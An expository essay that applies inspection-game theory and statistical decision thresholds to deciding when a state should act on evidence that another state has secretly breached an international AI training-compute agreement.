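# Inspection Games and Models of When to Act on Evidence of a Violation, Applied to AI Agreements

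## Evidence, alarms and the time left to respond

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector, who checks whether agreed rules are kept, and another party, who may gain by secretly breaking them. The inspector can check only part of what the other party does, and the findings are often ambiguous. Game theorists have built such models since the early 1960s, mainly for nuclear arms control, and later applied them to tax audits, customs patrols and fare evasion. Statisticians and economists have studied how strong the evidence of a violation must be before the inspector acts on it.

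Suppose two powers have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation unless it declares the run and lets the other side monitor it. Analysts in one country later notice three things about the other. An industrial site draws about ten megawatts of electricity, day and night. The sales records of several thousand AI chips end at a trading company. An informant reports that engineers from a leading laboratory have moved to a town near the site. All of this would fit an undeclared data centre, but the site could also be a smelter, the chip distributor could have been careless, and the informant could be repeating a rumour.

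The inspector is the state that gathers this evidence and decides whether to respond, though a joint international body could also fill this role. The inspected party is the state whose conduct is in question, and it becomes the violator once it breaks the rule.

The agreement is hypothetical, but people have proposed ones much like it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses nearly the same case, a US–Chinese agreement under which each side declares its large training runs in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement that would cap training outright. Four of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) specify a strict limit, between 10^24 and 10^27 arithmetic operations per training run. Governments have gone less far. In September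 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Proposals of this kind start from computing power because large training runs need large physical installations, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out. These installations can still be hard to identify from their power use. Roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw a steady ten megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants draw power in the same flat pattern. Gaps in chip records are also common. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Finding no hidden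 data centre is also weak evidence that none exists. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors using the usual methods would struggle to find one that is underwater or otherwise well hidden.

### False alarms and misses

The inspector can raise a false alarm when the inspected party has complied, or miss a violation by raising no alarm. The probability of a false alarm given compliance is usually written α, and the probability of a miss given a violation is written β. The detection probability is then 1 − β.

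For given evidence, the inspector can lower one of these error probabilities only by raising the other. Suppose the inspector summarises what it knows about the site in a single suspicion score. The score follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 if the other side complies and a mean of 1 if there is a hidden data centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The two curves overlap over most of their width. The inspector picks a cut-off and raises an alarm whenever the score is above it. The area under the compliance curve to the right of the cut-off is α, and the area under the violation curve to the left of it is β. Raising the cut-off therefore lowers α and raises β.

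Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the formula for this example. If *d* is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − d).

Putting in numbers gives the following miss probabilities:

| False alarm probability α | β with peaks 1 standard deviation apart | β with peaks 3 standard deviations apart |
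|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 2% |
| 10% | 61% | 4% |
| 5% | 74% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 25% |

With the weaker evidence, an inspector that keeps its false alarm rate at 1% will miss nine violations in ten. An inspector that tolerates no false alarms can never raise an alarm, so its β is 1. Only better evidence, which moves the peaks apart, lowers both error rates at once.

### From evidence to a threshold

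A single score is a convenient way to summarize evidence, but the general measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. In the picture, it is the height of the violation curve divided by the height of the compliance curve at the observed score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that if a test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds some constant, no other test with the same α has a smaller β.

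When the two curves have the same spread, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a cut-off on the score gives the same test as a cut-off on the ratio. However, Avenhaus and Krieger also work through a case in which the score varies twice as much under a violation as under compliance. The best test then raises an alarm at very low scores as well as at high ones. For example, if violators tamper with their electricity records, unusually low recorded use may be evidence of a violation.

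The likelihood ratio leaves out how probable a violation was to begin with. That is the prior, the probability that the inspector gives to a violation before it considers the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule joins the two, most simply in terms of odds:

odds of a violation after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

The inspector's estimate can depend heavily on whether the signs of a violation are independent. Suppose that it starts with a 5% probability of a violation, or odds of 1 to 19. It judges the power draw to be twice as probable under a violation as under compliance, the gap in the chip records three times and the informant's report five times. If the three signs are independent of one another, both under a violation and under compliance, the ratios multiply to 30. The odds become 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%. But if the informant is only repeating a rumour that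 the missing chips set off, the factor of five should be dropped, and the probability is 24%.

The evidence threshold is the strength of evidence at which the inspector acts. One can state it as a probability of violation or as a likelihood ratio, but converting between the two requires a prior. A 90% probability threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 171 if the prior probability of violation is 5%, and 36 if it is 20%. Two officials may therefore agree on a 90% threshold and on the strength of each piece of evidence, but still disagree about whether to act because their priors differ.

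### The deadline

An inspector with unlimited time could wait until the two curves hardly overlapped. In the AI case it probably has limited time. The breakout time runs from the start of a violation to the point where its gain can no longer be undone. For a secret training run that point may come when the model is finished, since the violator can then copy it and an order to close the data centre comes too late. Daley makes this point when he writes that detection after training and copying "provides information, not a warning". The inspector also needs time after it has found something. The response lag covers the time to assess the finding, decide on a response and make it take effect. The timing condition is then

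detection delay + response lag < breakout time.

The difference between breakout time and response lag is the response window, and the inspector must find the violation within it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading and a following country. If the follower secretly resumes work twelve months into the pause, it reaches the leader's frozen level 8.61 months later. A finding that arrives ten months after the breach is therefore about six weeks too late, even if the leader can respond the same day. With a response lag of two months, assumed here for illustration, the response window is 6.61 months. The example is useful for its structure, since Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any country could do.

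The window limits how good the evidence can get. Suppose the suspicion score averages independent monthly readings, and a violation shifts each reading by one standard deviation. Averaging *n* readings narrows both curves by a factor of √n, so it takes nine readings to separate the peaks by three standard deviations. Only six readings fit into 6.61 months. With six, the peaks are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, and a 5% false alarm rate comes with a 21% miss rate. Three more months of readings would lower the miss rate to 9% at the same false alarm rate. To keep misses at 9% with only six readings, an inspector has to accept more false alarms.

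Inspectors in other fields face the same limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses critical times ranging from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

### A violator that chooses

The inspected party decides whether, when and how to violate, and it will take the inspector's test into account, whereas the discussion so far has treated a violation as a chance event, like a fault in a machine. The inspected party can also interfere with the evidence. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate to conceal what it does. This makes the problem a game in the technical sense, meaning that each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own.

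Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the idea with a ticket inspector and a passenger. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the transport company €1.50. If the inspector checked everyone, everyone would pay, and the checks would waste money. If the inspector then stopped checking, nobody would pay, and checks would be worth their cost again. For any fixed pair of choices, one of the two players would rather switch.

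A pair of mixed strategies can be stable. A player with a mixed strategy chooses among its actions at random, with fixed probabilities. A passenger who pays loses €3, and one who dodges loses, on average, €60 times the probability of a check. These losses are equal when the inspector checks one passenger in twenty, which is the fare divided by the fine. The inspector spends €1.50 on a check and collects €60 if it catches a dodger, so it breaks even when one passenger in forty dodges. At these rates, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A set of strategies with that property is called an equilibrium (often a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash).

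Counterintuitively, if the company doubled the fare, the equilibrium rate of checks would double but the rate of fare-dodging would stay at one in forty, because that rate depends only on the cost of a check and the size of the fine. Avenhaus found that the figures for Munich roughly matched the predicted rate of checks. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of that cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual dodgers, who recognise the inspectors before they can check anyone.

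The train case differs from the AI case in three ways. A passenger either has a valid ticket or does not, so the model doesn't include false alarms. The train company can tolerate some fare dodging, while the parties to a training cap want no violations. A fine also works just as well a week later, but a response to a breach of the cap may not.

### Test bans, nuclear material and AI

The first inspection games came out of the attempt to ban nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, and in 1962 Melvin Dresher published what was probably the first inspection game in the open literature. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections and violates at most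 once.

This was close to the real dispute. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so checking a suspicious tremor might require a visit to the site. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. In Daley's view, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and neither followed from the science. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

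*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides earlier work into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, modellers worked mainly on the test ban and paid more attention to strategy than to measurement error. The second phase, from 1968 to about 1985, grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Inspectors compared the nuclear material recorded in a plant's books with the material they could measure, and had to decide whether a difference was measurement error or theft. To model that decision, theorists added statistical decision theory to the games, and with it α and β. In the third phase, from 1985, they turned to agreements with far-reaching verification, on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and to the apparent failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. They also began to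 examine how the technical and political sides of verification interact.

Work on AI agreements is recent, and most of it concerns how to find violations. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should trigger a response. Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, but he does not propose a level of proof. The analysts with the power readings, chip records and informant still need one. False alarms and missed violations both do harm, and the response window limits how much the inspector can learn before deciding. How should the evidence threshold depend on those two harms and the length of the window?

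## How much evidence is enough when the chance of a violation is taken as given

The simplest version of the problem has no deadline. The inspector has all the evidence it will get and must now respond or do nothing. This version also assumes that the inspected party doesn't react to the test.

Let F be the cost of responding to a party that complied, compared with leaving it alone. Let M be the cost of leaving a violation unanswered, compared with stopping it. Both are hard to estimate, but suppose for now that the inspector knows them. If *p* is the probability of a violation once the inspector has weighed the evidence, a response costs (1 − p)F on average and doing nothing costs pM. The inspector should respond when

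pM ≥ (1 − p)F, which is the same as p ≥ F/(F + M).

Suppose that F = 1 and M = 9, so an unanswered breach of the training cap is nine times as bad as a response to an innocent state. The threshold for responding is then a 10% chance of a violation. Among ten cases that each have a 10% chance, on average one is a violation and nine are not. The inspector has no reason to prefer responding to all ten over ignoring them, because nine mistaken responses and one unanswered violation each add up to a loss of 9.

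At this threshold, the inspector acts against a party it believes is probably innocent. Many people will find that hard to accept, but a higher threshold also implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. A government that requires a 90% probability before responding acts as if a false response were nine times as harmful as a missed violation.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) states the same rule for arms control. O'Neill assigns a value to each of the four combinations of one side violating or complying and the other accusing or not accusing, and F and M are differences between those values. The paper followed a decade in which Reagan administration officials had asked for verification with as little ambiguity as possible. Under this rule, ambiguity alone is no reason to avoid acting. Evidence is most ambiguous when it puts the probability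 of a violation at 50%, which is still five times the threshold in the example.

With a prior π, Bayes' rule turns the threshold into a condition on the evidence:

likelihood ratio ≥ (F/M) × (1 − π)/π.

For F = 1 and M = 9, a prior of 1% requires a likelihood ratio of 11. A prior of 10% requires a ratio of only 1, so any evidence that points towards a violation is enough. At a prior of 25%, the required ratio is one third, so the inspector should respond unless the evidence is more than three times as probable under compliance as under a violation.

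If the analysts disregard the informant, their evidence about the suspicious industrial site, from the power draw and the chip records, has a likelihood ratio of 6. A government with a 10% prior probability of a violation should respond to that evidence and a government with a 1% prior should not, and O'Neill points out that both are being consistent.

Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting M for B and F for H gives F/(F + M). In an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want near certainty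 before starting chemotherapy.

### A response that may fail

So far a response to a real violation has always stopped it. Suppose instead that it works with probability *r*. It then saves rM on average, and the threshold becomes F/(F + rM). With F = 1 and M = 9:

| Probability r that the response works | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% prior | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% prior |
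|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 50% | 18% | 22 | 2 |
| 20% | 36% | 55 | 5 |
| 10% | 53% | 110 | 10 |

One might expect an inspector with weak means to make up for them by acting on thinner evidence. In fact it needs more evidence, because a weak response saves less when the inspector is right and does just as much harm when it is wrong. If a violator has already copied its model, for example, an order to close the data centre has an *r* close to zero, and only near certainty could justify it as a way of undoing the violation. (This compares responding now with never responding. An inspector that expects *r* to fall while it waits has a further reason to act early.)

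The formula also assumes that a response has a downside only when the other side has complied, but trade sanctions hurt the state that imposes them whether or not the target is guilty. Djulbegovic and colleagues count the harm of a treatment for sick patients as well as healthy ones, which in the present notation gives a threshold of F/(rM). This raises the threshold from 18% to 22% at *r* = 50%, and from 36% to 56% at *r* = 20%. At *r* = 10% the threshold is above 100%, so no evidence could justify the response.

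Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, reaches a similar limit in a model of a nuclear test treaty. In one version, the other side either always complies or would be deterred by good verification. It can then be best not to verify at all, but only if challenging a violation does not reduce the damage, which corresponds to *r* = 0.

### Fixing the false alarm rate instead

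An inspector can also choose a test without stating any costs or priors. It sets the highest false alarm probability α it will accept, often 5%, and picks the test within that limit that has the highest detection probability. Neyman and Pearson (1933) developed this approach in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They doubted that probability theory could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not lead its user wrong too often in the long run.

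The Neyman-Pearson lemma leads to a cut-off on the likelihood ratio because findings with higher ratios add more detection for the same probability of a false alarm. The inspector ranks all possible findings by likelihood ratio and, starting from the top, marks them as grounds for an alarm until their combined probability under compliance reaches α. Any other test with the same α must replace some of these findings with lower-ranked ones, which makes it less likely to detect a violation.

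A measure of quality that leaves out α is useless, because an inspector could score 100% on detection probability by raising an alarm whatever it saw. O'Neill recounts that in 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, described how the intelligence community rated verification by detection probability alone, with "high confidence" starting at 90%.

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and noted that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. These considerations concern F and M, so an inspector that fixes α implicitly takes a position on them. *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Fauß and Zoubir, 2015) shows that, for tests that collect data over time,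 every pair of limits on the two error probabilities has a corresponding pair of cost coefficients that leads to the same test. The cut-off on the likelihood ratio is the ratio of those coefficients, which in the one-shot problem is (1 − π)F/(πM).

In the suspicion score example, with the compliance and violation curves one standard deviation apart, an α of 5% puts the cut-off at a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. This cut-off is right for an inspector with F = 1, M = 9 and a prior of 3.4%, and also for one that considers the two errors equally bad and has a prior of 24%. Two governments can therefore accept the same test while disagreeing about how likely a violation is and how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm.

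A 5% false alarm rate implies a different cut-off when the evidence improves. With the peaks four standard deviations apart, the cut-off is a likelihood ratio of 0.24, so the inspector would raise an alarm over a score that is about four times as probable under compliance as under a violation. With F = 1 and M = 9, that makes sense only if its prior probability of a violation is at least 31%. Otherwise it should use some of the improvement to lower α, especially since its miss rate is already below 1%.

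There are still good reasons to fix α. The parties to a treaty would otherwise have to agree on a prior probability of cheating for each party, and a government is unlikely to sign a text that puts its own probability at 20%. The inspector can also estimate α from sites it knows to be compliant, without a theory of who cheats.

A fixed α also treats compliant parties alike. Suppose the peaks are three standard deviations apart and two states both comply. Under the cost rule, with F = 1 and M = 9, a state with a prior of 1% has a false alarm probability of 1.1%, and a state with a prior of 10% has one of 6.7%. The second state is six times as likely to be falsely accused, purely because of its reputation.

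Acting only when the probability of a violation is at least 99% does not keep α, the share of compliers that set off an alarm, at 1%. That threshold limits the share of alarms that hit compliers. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, shows that the threshold does not keep α at 1% even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### Many sites and few violations

These two shares can differ greatly when violations are rare. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a test that looks for hidden training runs in a facility's power use. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging data, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. With five minutes of readings and an α of 1%, the test detects at least 96% of the runs that an operator makes no effort to hide.

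Suppose an inspector applies this test once to each of 1,000 sites, one of which hides a training run. The inspector should expect about ten false alarms and one true one. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 96, but the prior odds of a violation at any given site are 1 to 999, so the probability of a violation after an alarm is only about 9%, just under the 10% threshold.

Continuous monitoring multiplies the false alarms because each day contains 288 five-minute windows. The compliant sites would set off nearly 2,900 alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single test designed to keep α at 0.1% per run, however long the inspector watches. Within a day, the test still catches 87% of runs that use the most effective hiding strategy they found. An alarm from this test has a likelihood ratio of about 870, which raises the probability of a violation to 47%.

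I would expect real sites to do worse than that.

The 0.1% figure comes from a simulation of compliant sites, and Kimpson and colleagues note that harmless loads, such as running a finished model over a large batch of inputs, can produce a similar rhythm. If such loads raised the true α to 1%, the probability of a violation after an alarm would fall to 8%. Repeating the test would not help much, because the same harmless load would trigger the alarm again.

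Computer security has had this problem for decades. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detection system is of little use unless its false alarm rate is very low. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher found that most machine-learning systems still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand.

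Requiring many suspicious signs at once protects against false alerts less than it seems to. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 indicators per person and flags anyone who matches at least 15. Each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but the probability of matching at least 15 of the 1,000 is about 1 in 4,400. The system would therefore flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. An inspector that searches thousands of industrial sites for odd power use, chip purchases and staff movements could get false alerts for the same reason.

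In Pollanen's model, closer surveillance also produces more false alerts. If a person's expected number of chance matches doubles from five to ten, the probability of a false alert rises about 370-fold, to about 8%. A uniform cut-off therefore treats the parties unequally if the inspector watches some more closely than others.

The cost rule can handle rare violations if the inspector uses a realistic prior and applies the rule to each possible response separately. A site visit harms a compliant operator much less than sanctions do. Suppose it does 2% as much harm and would reliably lead to stopping a violation. A visit is then justified when the probability of a violation is above about 0.2%, so an alarm that leaves a 9% probability is more than enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise suggests combining satellite images and open-source information with inspections of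 suspect sites.

### How far the premises hold

The rule depends only on the ratio of M to F, but even that is uncertain. If M is between 3 and 30 times F, the threshold could be anywhere from 25% down to 3%. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* leaves the acceptable level of risk to each nation's political and military judgement.

The prior is harder to defend. An inspector that screens many sites can learn how often its alarms turn out to be true, but a new AI agreement between two powers would have no such record. Priors of 1% and 10% might both seem reasonable for a rival state, and moving from 1% to 10% lowers the required likelihood ratio from 11 to 1.

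The most doubtful premise is that the violator does not react to verification. O'Neill argues that a state that knows verification has improved will be less inclined to cheat, so the inspector's prior probability of a violation should depend on the test, even though that prior is used to set the test's threshold. In Weissenberger's model, however, a threshold based on fixed priors is still the better choice when the other side is unlikely to be a state that verification could deter.

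## How the threshold changes when the violator responds to it

If the inspector raises its evidence threshold, cheating becomes safer, and the prior probability of cheating that the inspector used to set the threshold is no longer right. A game-theoretic model therefore solves for the threshold and the probability of cheating together.

### Two choices on each side

*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) gives a small numerical example. The first number in each cell is the inspected party's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

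| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

As with the ticket inspector and the passenger, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to mix.

Let *y* be the probability of an inspection. The party's average payoff is −y + 2(1 − y) if it violates and 0 if it complies, so it is indifferent when y = 2/3. Let *q* be the probability of a violation. The inspector's average payoff is q − (1 − q) if it inspects and −2q if it does not, so it is indifferent when q = 1/4.

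Each side's probability again depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the party loses 4 instead of 1 when it is caught, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 1/3, but the party still violates a quarter of the time. The heavier penalty would deter the party at the old inspection rate, but the inspector would then have a reason to inspect less, until violating was worth the risk again. If an inspection costs the inspector 2 instead of 1, the inspection rate stays at 2/3 and the violation rate doubles to 1/2.

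Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call it a paradox that penalties have no effect on crime in this model. They argue that penalties do affect crime in finite groups whose members copy more successful peers. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between. These results depend on chance fluctuations in a population, so they probably have little bearing on an agreement between two powers.

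In the small game, certain compliance is unstable because inspections cost the inspector something. Under an AI agreement, the cost of monitoring may be trivial compared with what is at stake. Avenhaus considers an arms control game in which verification is free. If verification also never produces a false alarm, and the probability of missing a violation is low enough, the party complies and the inspector can keep verifying indefinitely without loss. This is no longer an equilibrium if false alarms are possible, because verifying a party that is certain to comply can only produce false alarms, so the inspector would rather stop.

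Avenhaus and Krieger find a similar pattern in games where inspectors check items such as seals, which are either broken or intact. These checks produce no false alarms, and the inspected party either complies or violates, mixing the two only in borderline cases. Ambiguous evidence is thus enough to make compliance with certainty unstable, even if gathering the evidence costs nothing.

### A test that can be wrong

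Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, let the inspector choose how strict its test should be. They had the accounting of nuclear material in mind. Their game has four outcomes, and this time the inspector's payoff comes first:

| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

The scale makes an undetected violation worth 1 to the violator and −1 to the inspector. In a false alarm, the inspector loses *e* and the innocent party loses *h*. In a justified alarm, the violator loses *b*, which is more than *h*, and the inspector loses *a*, which is less than 1 but more than 0 because even a violation that the inspector catches is worse for it than compliance.

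The inspector picks a false alarm probability α, and the quality of its evidence determines the lowest miss probability β it can achieve. A violator usually has several ways to cheat, and Avenhaus and Zamir assume that it chooses the one with the highest miss probability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same assumption about a state that wants to hide a violation, and concludes that a verification regime is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would detect a secret data centre 80% of the time but misuse of a declared one only 30% of the time, the violator would choose misuse, so the detection probability is 30%.

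Consider the party's choice first. If it complies, it can only lose from a false alarm, so its expected payoff is −hα. If it violates, it gains 1 with probability β and loses *b* with probability 1 − β, which comes to (1 + b)β − b. It is indifferent when the two are equal:

β = (b − hα)/(1 + b).

The party always violates if β is above this value and always complies if β is below it. But if the party always complies, every alarm is false and the inspector would rather raise none. In equilibrium, therefore, the test must satisfy the equation. Only one test does, because the available evidence determines β for each α.

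The inspector must also have no reason to move its cut-off. Its expected payoff is

−q[a + (1 − a)β] − (1 − q)eα.

Suppose it lowers the cut-off slightly, so that α rises and β falls. Each unit of extra α costs (1 − q)e. Each unit by which β falls is worth q(1 − a), since the inspector then loses *a* where it would have lost 1. If β′(α) is the slope of β as α changes, which is negative, the two effects cancel when

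q(1 − a) × (−β′(α)) = (1 − q)e, or 1/q = [e − (1 − a)β′(α)]/e.

The quantity −β′(α) is the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes borderline findings grounds for an alarm, and if those findings are 40 times as probable under a violation as under compliance, β falls 40 times as fast as α rises. The inspector's condition is therefore the cost rule with F = e, M = 1 − a and *q* as the prior, so the probability of a violation at the cut-off is e/(e + 1 − a).

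Under the cost rule, the inspector calculates a likelihood ratio from a prior and its own costs. When the violator responds to the threshold, the calculation runs in the opposite direction. The violator's payoffs determine the test, and therefore the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. The inspector's costs then determine how often the violator would have to cheat for the cost rule to give that ratio.

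### A worked case

Suppose a suspicion score's compliance and violation curves lie two standard deviations apart. Let b = 4 and h = 1, so the party loses four times as much from a justified alarm as it would gain from an undetected violation, and loses as much from a false alarm as it would gain from that violation. For the inspector, let a = 0.5 and e = 0.2.

The indifference condition is β = 0.8 − 0.2α. Only one test on the bell curves satisfies it. Its cut-off is 2.84 standard deviations above the compliance mean, which gives an α of 0.23% and a β of 80%. The likelihood ratio at that cut-off is about 40, so the second condition becomes 1/q = (0.2 + 0.5 × 40)/0.2, or about 100, and the party violates with a probability of 1%.

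This inspector misses 80% of violations, but with a penalty of four times the gain, a one-in-five chance of getting caught is enough to make violating no better than complying. The cut-off is also so high that the inspector would not respond to the signs at the suspicious industrial site, which had a combined likelihood ratio of 30 even with the informant counted as independent.

Suppose that false alarms become twice as bad for the inspector, so e = 0.4. An inspector that still assumed a 1% prior would apply the cost rule and require a likelihood ratio of about 79, which would raise its miss rate to 88%. Violating would then be worth 0.88 − 4 × 0.12, or about 0.4, and complying roughly zero, so the party would violate every time and the 1% prior would be badly wrong. In equilibrium, the test and its false alarm rate for compliant parties stay the same, but the party violates more often.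 Its probability of violating rises to 2%, and at that prior a likelihood ratio of 40 is again the right threshold.

The same payoffs with better or worse evidence give the following equilibria:

| Distance between the peaks (standard deviations) | False alarm probability α | Miss probability β | Violation probability q | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 29% | 29% |
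| 1 | 3.5% | 79% | 9.7% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 80% | 1.0% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 80% | 0.04% | 54% |

In the first row, the evidence carries no information, so alarms are random. Avenhaus and Zamir point out that their game then reduces to an ordinary two-by-two game, with α = 1/(1 + b − h) and q = e/(1 + e − a). The penalty *b* does not appear in the formula for *q*, so the paradox about penalties returns.

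Further down the table, the evidence improves but the miss rate, β, barely changes, because the violator's incentives hold it near 80%. This lets the inspector use the better evidence to cut false alarms. The last two columns show that violations become rare as the evidence improves, although nearly half of the alarms are still false even with the best evidence.

When the evidence is informative, heavier penalties do reduce cheating. If the penalty *b* rises from 4 to 9 and the peaks stay two standard deviations apart, the miss rate increases to 90% and the violation probability falls from 1% to about 0.4%. The heavier penalty lets the inspector use a stricter cut-off, where the likelihood ratio is 96, so even a small probability of cheating justifies an alarm.

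For a given quality of evidence, the violator's incentives determine the error rates, and the inspector's payoffs then determine how often cheating occurs. This conflicts with the habit of setting the false alarm probability, α, by convention. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI operator has removed certain data from a trained model. The auditor chooses how intensively to audit, but α is a conventional figure, commonly 5% or lower. Avenhaus and Krieger accept such conventions in medical and biological research but reject them for nuclear safeguards, where a false alarm can seriously harm both sides and so should be counted in the payoffs.

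With the peaks two standard deviations apart, an α of 5% would give a miss rate of only 36%, and the party in the worked case would certainly comply. But the inspector, knowing this, would have no reason to act on any alarm, and the party could see that too unless something bound the inspector to act.

### Two periods and a chance to stop

In the worked case, the inspector decides once, after all the evidence is in. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a game with two accounting periods. The violator needs a critical amount of nuclear material and can split the theft between the periods. After each period, both sides see the difference between the recorded and measured stock, which contains random error. The inspector can raise an alarm after the first period, which ends the game, or wait for the second. If the inspector waits, the violator can steal the rest or give up. Waiting also adds to the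 inspector's loss if the violator stole material in the first period, in proportion to the amount stolen and to a time factor.

The equations have no neat solution, so Avenhaus and Zamir solved them numerically. They assumed that an alarm costs each side the same whether or not it is justified, which in the earlier notation means e = a and h = b. The cost rule's threshold F/(F + M) is then simply *a*. With b = 1.2 and a time factor of 0.05, they found:

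| Inspector's cost of an alarm a | False alarm probability α | Miss probability β | Violation probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.3% | 46.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 46.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.7 | 15.4% | 46.2% | 58.1% |
| 0.9 | 16.0% | 45.8% | 84.1% |

At the end of the second period, the inspector in the top row acts once the probability of a violation reaches 10%, while the one in the bottom row waits for 90%, yet their false alarm rates are almost the same. The bottom-row inspector can reach 90% on modest evidence because it faces a party that cheats most of the time. It even raises alarms in the first period more readily than the top-row inspector, although it loses nine times as much from an alarm.

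The false alarm rates are high because the evidence is weak; they correspond to curves only about 1.1 standard deviations apart. The violation rates in the lower rows are extreme partly because, when *a* is 0.9, catching a violation is hardly better for the inspector than missing it. Alarms are then worthwhile only if violations are very frequent.

Avenhaus and Zamir then held *a* at 0.8 and varied the violator's penalty:

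| Violator's cost of an alarm b | False alarm probability α | Miss probability β | Violation probability q | Probability of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 14% | 87% | 12% |
| 1.6 | 11% | 55% | 65% | 36% |
| 2.8 | 5% | 70% | 54% | 38% |
| 6.0 | 2% | 84% | 41% | 35% |

Heavier penalties make violations less common, and the inspector responds by raising fewer alarms, since a larger share of them would be false. At first the miss rate rises so fast that undetected violations become three times as frequent, even though there are fewer violations overall. The inspector is still better off with the heavier penalty, because alarms and detected violations also reduce its payoff. But if a model trained secretly in breach of a training cap cannot be recalled, the frequency of undetected violations (the last column) may matter more than the inspector's average payoff. In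 this example, that frequency is higher under a moderate penalty than under a light one.

The time factor changes how both sides play more than it changes the result. Without it, the inspector never raises an alarm after the first period and instead tests the sum of the two differences after the second. A violator facing equal measurement errors in both periods then takes half the material in each. With *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 1.2, raising the time factor from 0.05 to 0.6 halves the difference that triggers a first-period alarm, and the violator takes only 39% of the material in the first period. The false alarm rate rises from 15% to 17%, and the violation probability stays at about 28%. Avenhaus and Zamir call the effect on performance negligible, although with *a* at 0.9 the false alarm rate rises from 16% to 25%.

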